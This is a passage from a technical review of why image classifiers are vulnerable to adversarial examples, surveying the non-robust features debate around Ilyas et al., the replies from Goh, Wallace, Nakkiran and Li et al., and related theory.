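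The failure needs both label noise and pixel noise. About 1,000 training pictures have the wrong label, and a white picture labelled "black" differs from other white pictures only in its pixel noise, so the network has to respond to that noise to fit the label. If all the labels were right, the network could fit them using brightness alone. Without pixel noise, all white pictures would be identical, and no function could give some of them a different label.

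The network also has to train long enough to overfit. It learned the brightness rule early and was still robust after the first of its 20 passes through the data. It became fragile later, while fitting the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues likewise noted that standard networks stay robust on the squares without label noise or overfitting.

A change of 0.01 can do this even though the pictures already contain noise ten times as large because, as in the linear argument, random noise mostly cancels out while an aligned perturbation adds up. If part of the network sums all 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size and mixed signs, the noise typically moves the sum by 3.2 times the size of a weight, and the aligned perturbation moves it by 30.7 times that size.

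The squares show that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile predictive pattern. They are weaker evidence about photographs, because a tenth of the squares' labels were deliberately corrupted, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 are fragile without that corruption.

### Weights left over from initialisation

An SVM puts no weight on directions in which the data are completely flat, but a neural network usually does, because its weights start at random values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks of the form

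N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x),

in which each of m hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and outputs it if it is positive, and zero otherwise (a unit known as a ReLU). The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. They assumed that all the data lie in a flat subspace, leaving ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it, and that training adjusts only the wᵢ. Every update to wᵢ is then a combination of training inputs and lies inside the subspace. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the data stays exactly as it was at initialisation.

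These leftover weights make the output sensitive to changes that no real input exhibits. If k of the m neurons are active at some point in the subspace, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has, with high probability, a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

When half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are off the data, this is about 0.35, whatever the input dimension d. A typical input has length around √d, so in high dimensions a step that is tiny relative to the input can change the output substantially.

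A large gradient does not guarantee that the label will flip, since neurons can switch on or off as the input changes. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved separately that a label-flipping perturbation exists, with a length of at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where k′ counts the active neurons that push towards the other label. Its direction is the same for every input. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons when the input has 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues regard this restriction as a limitation of their proof technique, and they saw the same effect in experiments with deeper networks.

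In this setting, starting with smaller weights reduces the perpendicular gradient, because less of the initialisation remains after training. Reducing the initial variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) brings the gradient down to at most 1/√d. An ℓ2 penalty also works, because it shrinks the leftover weights by a constant factor at every step and nothing in the data increases them again. In an experiment on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, a smaller first-layer initialisation made a three-layer network more robust to perturbations off the subspace, but made almost no difference to its robustness within the subspace.

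Real images lie only approximately in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. Training can still move weights along those 2,856 components, though slowly, and some of them carry label information, as Goh found for trucks and frogs. The theorem covers only directions with exactly zero variance, so we cannot use it to work out how much of a network's sensitivity along these components is left over from initialisation.

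### Training that passes over robust networks

When many settings of the weights fit the data, the training method favours some of them, a tendency called implicit bias. Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Their data form k Gaussian clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster means have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The number k is not too large, and each class has a fair share of the clusters.

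A robust network for this task gives each cluster its own neuron, which stays off for inputs from every other cluster. But gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) does not find this network. Once a two-layer ReLU network fits the training data, gradient flow moves its weights towards a solution that meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. The margin is the network's lowest score for the correct class on any training example, relative to the size of its weights. Frei and colleagues showed that every network meeting these conditions classifies new inputs well, whatever its width, but that a perturbation of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify them.

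Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates and the data form 100 exactly perpendicular clusters with no noise. The robust network withstands any change shorter than 50. A linear classifier whose weights are the sum of one class's cluster means minus the sum of the other's has a boundary only 10 from each data point. Frei and colleagues used this linear classifier to explain intuitively why trained networks are fragile.

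The perturbation here moves an input along that same signed sum of cluster means, which predicts the label almost perfectly. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, although this result is sometimes grouped with those on useless directions. The same perturbation works on nearly every input and on every network that gradient flow might reach. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved earlier, in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), that one perturbation likewise works on all such networks when the training points themselves are nearly perpendicular. In both cases the fragile pattern is informative, and the network is vulnerable because of how training uses it.

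Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Averaging* that, for exactly perpendicular clusters and small initial weights, gradient descent aligns every neuron with the average of all the cluster means in its class. If the training labels name the cluster instead of the class, each neuron aligns with one cluster and the network tolerates perturbations about √k times larger. The proof assumes that the number of inputs is at least of order k¹⁰, far more than any real dataset with ten classes contains. Still, when Li and colleagues merged CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes, ResNet18s trained on the original ten labels distinguished the groups more robustly than ones trained on the two group labels.

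Changing the neurons can have a similar effect. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) replaced the ReLU with a version raised to a power above 2, which responds weakly unless an input points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's weights. They proved that gradient flow then produces a classifier nearly as robust as any can be on this data, without adversarial training, if the initial weights are small and balanced, the loss is squared error and the clusters are tight enough. In a simulation with 20 clusters, a standard ReLU network and a deeper one both stayed fragile. Robustness need not reduce accuracy here, unlike in the two-number example, because the most accurate classifier for these clusters is also nearly as robust as possible.

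Even when training moves towards a robust solution, it may do so very slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, at −1 and +1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but for almost every choice of initial weights, its distance from 0 after t steps is of order 1/ln(t). Halving that distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and halving it again takes a trillion. The rate is slow because the boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a value fixed by the initial weights, while its denominator grows only like ln(t). The initial weights continue to affect the boundary, as in the networks of Melamed and colleagues, but here their effect fades. Smorodinsky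 and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but they proved the rate only for this one.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

A weight along an uninformative direction may be left over from initialisation or fitted to chance patterns in the training sample. These two origins lead to different predictions about transfer.

| Test | The pattern predicts the label | The weight is left over from initialisation | The weight fits accidents of the sample |
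|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another network | Likely, even with different training data | None expected if the random starts differ | Possible if the networks share training data |
| Learning from the perturbations alone | Better than chance on ordinary inputs | No better than chance | No better than chance |
| Regularisation or smaller initial weights | Robustness usually costs accuracy | More robust, with little loss of accuracy | More robust, with equal or better accuracy |

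Transfer between networks gives the best evidence that a perturbation exploits a predictive pattern when the networks have different random starts and separately drawn training data. The decision boundaries of two unregularised SVMs trained on the same noise images would tilt the same way, so a perturbation made for one would fool the other even though it exploits nothing predictive. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of MNIST, which is hard to explain by initialisation or by accidents of a shared sample, though similar designs could still give the networks the same quirks.

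Ilyas and colleagues tested learnability by training new networks on their perturbed, relabelled pictures. This test most directly addresses whether the perturbations contain label information, but success would not mean that all adversarial examples do.

The effects of regularisation are harder to interpret. If fragility came only from overfitting or leftover weights, then cleaner labels, earlier stopping or a penalty on weights should remove it without reducing accuracy. But finer labels or a different activation function also make the cluster models robust without reducing accuracy, even though the fragile direction in those models is highly predictive. A failed penalty doesn't rule out useless tilting either, because the SVM trained on whitened digits was regularised and remained extremely fragile.

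## Experiments that train on imperceptible patterns alone

Ilyas and colleagues ran their learnability tests on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, cat and insect. They built four training sets from each collection. Two contain pictures rebuilt to keep only the features that a particular network uses, and two contain slightly perturbed pictures with new labels, most or all of them wrong. They then trained new networks on these sets in the standard way and tested them on the original test pictures.

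### Rebuilding pictures from a network's activations

The last layer before a classifier's output turns a picture x into a list of activations, g(x), and the output layer just adds these up with weights. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treated these activations as the full set of features that the network uses. To make the "robust" set, they adversarially trained a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network, and did the following for every training picture x with label y:

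1. They drew another training picture at random.
2. They adjusted its pixel values by gradient descent until its activations came close to those of x, minimising ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, where x_r is the adjusted picture.
3. They stored x_r with the label y.

For CIFAR-10, the descent took 1,000 steps of length 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

The descent starts from a random picture because, if it started from x itself, the activations would match at once and x_r would keep every feature of x, robust or not. With a random start, x_r keeps the starting picture's features that the network does not use. That picture's class is unrelated to y, so on average those features do not help to predict y. Ilyas and colleagues had to assume that matching the activations does not change these features, since they had no access to features that the network does not use.

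They made the "non-robust" set the same way, but with a ResNet50 from standard training. The table gives the resulting networks' accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures and on the same pictures under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
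| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Standard training on the robust set produced a network that withstood many attacks, although it had never seen an adversarial example. Longer attacks of up to 2,500 steps and attacks with a different loss lowered its accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Other researchers later disputed the result. The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to build the set. Under attacks with ε = 0.25, it correctly classified 77.3% of its own training pictures, 62.5% of new pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test pictures. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from overfitting, and part from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary pictures.

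Pictures in the non-robust set tend to look like the random picture the descent started from, so most of the labels seem arbitrary to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. When the descent started from random noise instead, this accuracy dropped to 45.6%, while the accuracy of a network trained on the robust set fell only slightly, to 84.1%. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the larger drop occurred because the non-robust pictures built from noise were too unlike the test pictures. They also trained networks of other designs on the two sets and got the same results, so the rebuilt pictures do not simply encode the weights of one ResNet50.

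The procedure does not limit how much a picture may change from its starting point, so the non-robust set is weak evidence about perturbations of a fixed small size. The two mislabelled sets test such perturbations directly.

### Training on wrong labels

To build a mislabelled set, Ilyas and colleagues gave each picture a target class and used projected gradient descent to find a small change that made a standard ResNet50 assign the picture to that class. They stored the perturbed picture with the target class as its label. For CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The budget for Restricted ImageNet was 3.

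In one version, they drew the target at random from all the classes, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures kept their correct label by chance. In the other, a fixed rule moved every class to the next one on the list, and every label was wrong. Networks trained on these sets had the following accuracies on ordinary test pictures:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
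| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so if the test set keeps that proportion, a network that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time. But a network would not learn that answer from the fixed-target set. If the relabeling rule follows the order in which the paper lists the classes, the most common training label is "cat", and only about 10% of the pictures, all of them insects, are labeled "dog".

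The fixed-target set is the stricter test. In that order, "cat" comes after "dog", so every dog picture has the label "cat", and every cat picture has the label "frog". A dog's snout and ears predict "cat" perfectly during training, but a network that relied on them would label every ordinary dog a cat and score zero on the test set. A network that recognises ordinary cats must have learned a faint "cat" pattern from pictures of dogs, and that pattern must outweigh the cat's visible features, which training linked to "frog".

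With random targets, snouts and ears occur equally often with every label, so they do not mislead the network and may even help it slightly. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this with a single robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary that can move it by 0.1. Suppose each picture is labelled "cat" or "dog" at random and the attack moves the feature towards that label. Among pictures labelled "cat", the feature is then 1.1 for cats and −0.9 for dogs, an average of 0.1. Pictures labelled "dog" average −0.1, so a network could learn the correct rule from this robust feature. If all the labels are swapped instead, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog and has a value of −0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong label.

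To check how much the network had relied on visible features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 test pictures with the same fixed rule. The network trained on fixed targets matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of the pictures and the true labels on 43.7%, so it had relied much more on the faint patterns. They also built a control set with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions such small changes rarely alter. A new network trained on that set matched the shifted labels on 65.5% of the pictures and the true labels on 5.8%. The fixed-target procedure alone therefore does not produce a network that classifies ordinary pictures correctly.

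Accuracy was similar on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of pictures that no one had used to tune these methods. It was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones, so chance patterns in the original test set cannot explain the results.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports the reverse experiment. Adversarially perturbed pictures keep their original labels, so the visible features match the label while the perturbations match a different class. Classifiers trained on these pictures fail on natural images. Pictures of the same kind are useful for training if they are labeled with the adversarial class. In both experiments, the perturbations influenced what the networks learned more than the visible objects did.

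### Which architectures learn from the perturbations

If adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features, the architectures that learn most from the perturbations should also be the easiest to fool by transfer. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with the ResNet50 and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. Separately, they trained the same five architectures on the original data and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet50 fooled them.

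Transferred attacks more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the perturbations. The pattern was the same when an attack counted as successful only if the second network chose the intended class. This result is harder to explain by general fragility, since a fragile network could make any mistake.

However, the correlation is based on only five architectures and does not show why some of them share more features with the ResNet50. The plot would look the same whether the features are so prominent in the data that most networks find them or are easy to learn only for networks of a similar design.

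### Leaking robust features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much a network could learn from the random-target set through robust features alone. Goh took ten linear features, one for each class, from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, he could verify exactly how they behave under any ℓ2 perturbation of length up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier on only these ten feature values for each mislabelled picture, and tested it on ordinary pictures.

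Training on random targets gave 23.5% accuracy, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, so the ten features account for about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Goh pointed out that the true share may be larger, because a deep network could also use nonlinear robust features. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the network's accuracy on Restricted ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues got a similar accuracy, 25.2%, in a control experiment that used random targets and perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network.

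Training on fixed targets gave the linear classifier only 6.81% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because it learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes, as the experiment intended. Goh concluded that leakage explains some of the random-target result, but found it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the accuracy in the fixed-target experiment. He verified robustness only up to 0.25, while the perturbations in the data had lengths of up to 0.5, so some of his features might not be robust to the larger perturbations. Still, if the perturbations had reversed these features, the fixed-target score should have been above chance.

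Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target set partly because of this concern. The lower fixed-target figures are better evidence for non-robust features, because the random-target figures of 63.3% and 87.9% reflect a mix of robust and non-robust information in unknown proportions.

### Distilling the first network

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that these experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs. The labels in the mislabelled sets look wrong to people, but they are the labels the first network gives to the perturbed pictures. The first network was trained on correct labels, so the new network could pick up some of what it had learned from these outputs.

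To show that the perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, and it classified 63.1% of the test pictures correctly. He then ran it on the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labelling each with the network's incorrect answer. A new ResNet18 trained on these unmodified, mislabelled pictures classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly.

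The training pictures can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a network on MNIST digits to 99.1% accuracy and used it to label Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained only on the clothes and these labels then classified 91.04% of the MNIST digits correctly. Rescaling the clothing pictures to the average brightness and contrast of the digits raised this to 94.5%.

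The data in his smallest example had no predictive pattern. He placed 32 points at random in a square, randomly gave each one of two labels, and trained a small network to fit them all. He then trained a second network on adversarial examples for the first, labelled with the first network's predictions. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Since those labels were random, it must have recovered part of the first network's decision boundary rather than a pattern in the data.

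Engstrom and colleagues answered that if the first CIFAR-10 network's perturbations had changed only features that do not generalise, a second network that learned those features would have failed on new test pictures. They agreed that the second network learns features from the first, and said that this was their own hypothesis. In their experiments the second network could have a different architecture, so it could not be copying the first one's weights.

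Engstrom and colleagues also doubted that the two-dimensional example is good evidence about deep networks. A linear classifier with d inputs has so few parameters that its outputs on about d + 1 points can determine it. Deep networks can fit arbitrary labels on more points than a typical training set contains, and earlier researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet18 from its outputs on random noise. Engstrom and colleagues also cited a set of perturbations by Nakkiran that fooled the first network but from which a new network learned nothing, so a new network doesn't necessarily learn from labels that match the first network's outputs.

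This reply is convincing for the CIFAR-10 experiments, because they measured accuracy on pictures neither network had seen in training. In the 32-point example there was nothing to generalise, and Wallace tested the second network on the points the first had memorised. Distillation describes how information passes from the first network to the second through the first network's answers, but not whether that information is a useful pattern in photographs or a quirk of one network. The test accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that it is a useful pattern.

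Wallace's experiment shows, however, that good accuracy after training on wrong labels does not prove that the useful information was invisible. A half-trained network's mistakes can be based on visible features. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a horse on green grass that the network calls a frog because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network can learn that association from the mislabelled horse, even though the green background is plainly visible. The fixed-target set comes closer to a proof because its labels consistently pair visible features with the wrong class.

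### What Ilyas and colleagues claimed

The abstract of the 2019 paper says that adversarial examples can be "directly attributed to the presence of *non-robust features*". Despite the paper's caveat, this wording suggests that all adversarial examples come from such features. After responses from Goh, Wallace, Nakkiran and others, Engstrom and colleagues restated the claim more carefully.

They described two possible worlds. In "World 1", a network is merely oversensitive to useless directions, and in "World 2", it relies on informative ones. They concluded that World 1 cannot be the whole explanation, because the new networks learned to classify ordinary pictures from the perturbations. Removing bugs such as overfitting will therefore not be enough to make networks robust.

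They did not claim that adversarial examples can never be bugs. Other researchers had already disproved that in theory, and Nakkiran's black and white squares disproved it in practice. They also did not claim that the dataset is the only cause. The choice of network can matter too, because a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only some architectures can learn.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* does claim that the dataset is partly responsible for networks' fragility. Its evidence is that networks trained in the standard way on the robust set were fairly robust, even though they used components suspected of causing fragility, such as stochastic gradient descent and batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training). If that result holds, no such component can make networks fragile on every dataset.

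Ilyas and colleagues also argued that researchers cannot make a standard network interpretable after training it, and would have to change the training itself. As long as a network relies on patterns that people cannot understand, an explanation built only from patterns they do understand must leave out part of what the network uses.

### When learning from perturbations is provable

The experiments show that networks can learn from perturbations, but they do not explain how a pattern that looks like noise comes to contain a class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof for a simple case. They considered two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero. The N training pictures have to be nearly perpendicular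 to one another as vectors. After unlimited training, an earlier theorem shows, such a network classifies an input z by the sign of a linear function,

f(z) = Σ λₙyₙ(xₙ·z),

where xₙ is a training picture, yₙ is its label and λₙ is a positive weight.

The best attack on this function moves a picture a distance ε along the direction Σ λₙyₙxₙ, or the opposite way, depending on the target. Every perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of all the training pictures, with each picture added or subtracted according to its label. People cannot make out anything in this sum, but it contains information about every labelled picture in the dataset.

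Now a second network trains on the perturbed pictures with target labels tₙ. If these pictures are also nearly perpendicular, it classifies z by the sign of

Σ λ′ₙtₙ(xₙ·z) / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · f(z) / ‖Σ λₙyₙxₙ‖,

where the λ′ₙ are again positive weights. The part before the plus sign comes from the pictures and their new labels. The part with ε comes from the perturbations, and it is the first network's function f multiplied by a positive number. When this part is larger, the two networks give the same answer.

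With random targets, the contributions of the pictures mostly cancel, while the perturbations all reinforce the same function. If z has d values and resembles every training picture slightly, the pictures contribute at most on the order of d/N and the perturbations on the order of d/√N. The perturbations' contribution is then larger by a factor that grows like √N. The exceptions in the proof are inputs that closely resemble a few training pictures and hardly resemble the rest, for which both contributions can be of the same order.

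The theorem does not cover the stricter experiment. With two classes, a fixed target reverses every label, so the pictures no longer cancel out. Kumano and colleagues treated this case separately by also assuming that standard classifiers concentrate on non-robust features, which is close to what the experiment was meant to test. Their main results do not distinguish between robust and non-robust features in a perturbation.

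The proof also requires very small perturbations, of order √(d/N), whereas attacks in practice use budgets of order √d. For N = 50,000 training pictures, the two scales differ by a factor of more than 200.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) later removed the restrictions on the data and the budget, but assumed a hidden layer so wide that each neuron's weights barely change during training. A one-step gradient attack on such a network again produces a weighted sum of the training pictures, plus a remainder. Pictures similar to the one under attack get more weight, and the remainder matters less as the number of inputs or the training time grows.

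They proved that the two networks agree on an input z if a simplified formula for each network gives a value far enough from zero at z and the two values have the same sign. The same-sign condition assumes much of the conclusion, but Kumano and colleagues found that it holds whenever z is consistently similar to the training pictures of one class and dissimilar to those of the other. More input dimensions always make the conditions easier to meet, whereas larger perturbations, more pictures and longer training help only up to a point.

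The required width grows at least with the square of the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, that square is 9.4 million, before any other factors. In simulations with 100 inputs, about 100 neurons were enough. Both papers cover only shallow networks, in which the recovered features are sums of raw pictures. Deep networks presumably also use more abstract features, and these proofs don't explain how a perturbation could carry those.

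The earlier of the two papers also repeated the experiments on real pictures, choosing random targets only from the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations, a deep network reached 77.1% accuracy with random targets and 42.8% with fixed ones. The random-target result therefore does not depend on the tenth of labels that were correct by chance in the original experiment. On MNIST, with perturbations of just a few pixels, accuracy was 28.4% with random targets but only 0.71% with fixed ones, so in the fixed-target case the network learned almost entirely from the visible digits.

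Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise, which removes every visible feature of the original pictures. They proved that their simple network can learn from such data, and that the two networks match even more closely than they do with natural pictures. In experiments, networks trained on noise with ℓ2 perturbations reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, both well above chance, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. They suggested that noise may differ too much from photographs for what a network learns from noise to apply to photographs. The evidence that networks can learn from perturbations on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from perturbations added to real photographs.

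## Counter-experiments: perturbations that teach nothing and features that do not carry over

Ilyas and colleagues trained on perturbations made with projected gradient descent. Nakkiran suspected that this method picks up predictive patterns that an attack does not need. When an attack pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", for instance, the gradient may make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. He designed an attack to avoid such patterns.

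### Adversarial examples that fool one network

Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more on the same data from different random starts. An ordinary targeted attack lowers L(f, x, t), the loss of the attacked network f on picture x for a wrong label t. His attack lowers

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are the other ten networks and y is the correct label. The perturbation therefore has to change the answer of f while the other ten keep giving the right one. He used ten steps, with a budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 2.5 in ℓ2. The second is five times the ℓ2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

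He then counted how often a freshly trained ResNet18, not one of the ten, classified the perturbed pictures as the target class. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment and compared the new network's predictions on ordinary pictures with both the true labels and the shifted ones.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | After retraining, matches true labels | After retraining, matches shifted labels |
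|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Almost every image has a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit that fools one network but hardly any others. A network trained on images perturbed this way learns to give the visible objects their shifted labels, so it scores below chance against the true labels.

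The 2.5% does not quite prove that the perturbations contain no pattern. The extra term rewards changes that make the other ten networks surer of the original class, so the perturbations could contain faint patterns of that class. The fixed shift would pair those patterns with the wrong label too, which would also lower accuracy on the true labels. Random targets remove this ambiguity, because the original class then has no relation to the new label. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran both versions. Networks trained on Nakkiran's kind of perturbation reached 11.3% with random targets, where guessing gives 10%, and 7.8% with fixed ones. With ordinary perturbations, the figures were 62.0% and 33.4%. Nakkiran's perturbations evidently contain almost no information about the class they target.

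Adversarial pictures made by Nakkiran's method also tend to stop working when the image is slightly altered. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial pictures made with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that the network had seen during training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them.

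Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result and argued that it supports their case. If adversarial examples transfer because networks share predictive patterns, then perturbations built not to transfer should also be useless for training, and they were. When they added Nakkiran's set to their earlier plot of learning against transfer, the new point fell on the trend line. This is a fair account of transfer, but an attacker who has the network's weights does not need transfer, and Nakkiran's attack succeeded almost as often as the ordinary one. Teaching a network to ignore non-robust features would therefore not necessarily protect it from such an attacker.

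Engstrom and colleagues' reply is weaker on another point, Nakkiran's suggestion that ordinary attacks merely leak some predictive patterns into the picture. They answered that a small leak would leave the new network relying mostly on visible objects, whereas their own fixed-target network matched the true labels far more often than the shifted ones. With Nakkiran's ordinary ℓ2 attack, the network also matched the true labels more often, but only narrowly. With his ordinary ℓ∞ attack, it matched the shifted labels more often, 40.4% against 23.7% for the true labels. Whether faint patterns outweigh visible ones therefore depends on the attack and its budget. Even 23.7% is well above what a network would get from the visible objects alone, so the leak is still large.

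### Other ways of training

Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of non-robust features only in supervised learning, where the network sees a label for every picture. Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that this test was too narrow. They compared non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training pictures so that the network learns to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. A network can use such a pattern to classify pictures even though it isn't a feature of the objects in them. They proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training.

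They chose three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion models learn to remove random noise.

After each kind of training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations, this time with labels, and measured its accuracy on the test pictures. They divided this by the accuracy that the same method reached after training on the original pictures, and called the ratio relative usefulness. A feature set's cross-paradigm usefulness is its lowest ratio over the four methods, which include supervised learning. Li and colleagues measured it for robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, which they had built using supervised networks, following Ilyas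 and colleagues.

| Pictures rebuilt to contain | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| Non-robust features | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |

Under supervised learning, non-robust features were slightly more useful than robust ones. Under every other method, they lost about half their usefulness or more. The drop was steeper on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, where the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning and no higher than 0.141 with any other method.

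Adversarial examples made for one supervised network also transferred well to supervised networks with other architectures, but poorly to networks trained by another method, even ones with the same architecture. The poor transfer is partly due to how one attacks a contrastive network. Attacking the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues dropped the random alterations, the extra output layer and the comparison with other pictures from the attack, and just pushed the activations away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues concluded that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

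The comparison with backdoors does not justify requiring a feature to be useful under every method before calling it real. A backdoor pattern predicts the label only because somebody put it in the training data, while non-robust features predict the labels of unaltered test photographs. Taking a feature's lowest score across methods also makes the result depend on the least suitable method. For example, a method that trained on black-and-white copies would give colour a low score, even though colour helps to tell a frog from a truck.

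Masked image modelling gives a network little incentive to learn these features. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues let the robust pictures change without limit but kept each non-robust picture within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from its starting picture. When a network learns by filling in pixels, ignoring a pattern that small adds less than 0.0001 to the average squared error per pixel value. Labels would make the pattern worth learning, but this training doesn't use them. This is the problem of low variance again, because the training method itself gives more weight to larger patterns.

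Faintness is only part of the explanation, however. Li and colleagues also built non-robust sets from networks trained without labels. A set derived from a contrastive network, again starting from real pictures, gave 41.8% accuracy under contrastive learning and 22.2% under supervised learning. Contrastive learning can evidently pick up faint patterns, but it favours different ones than supervised learning does. This is the paper's more solid result. Which non-robust features a network uses depends on its training task as well as on the photographs, and this limits how far attacks transfer. This does not show that the features are unreal, and Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed that some useful features might be learnable only by some networks.

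### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) questioned whether a feature must be either a real pattern or noise. He accepted that non-robust features predict labels on new data and so cannot be mere overfitting, but argued that some of them may be artefacts, patterns that arise from an interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. A lens flare in a photograph contains information about the position and brightness of a light source, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner's own example is the migraine aura he reliably got from sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest on a cycling route in Germany. The aura predicted the forest perfectly during his time there, but it was not a property of the forest.

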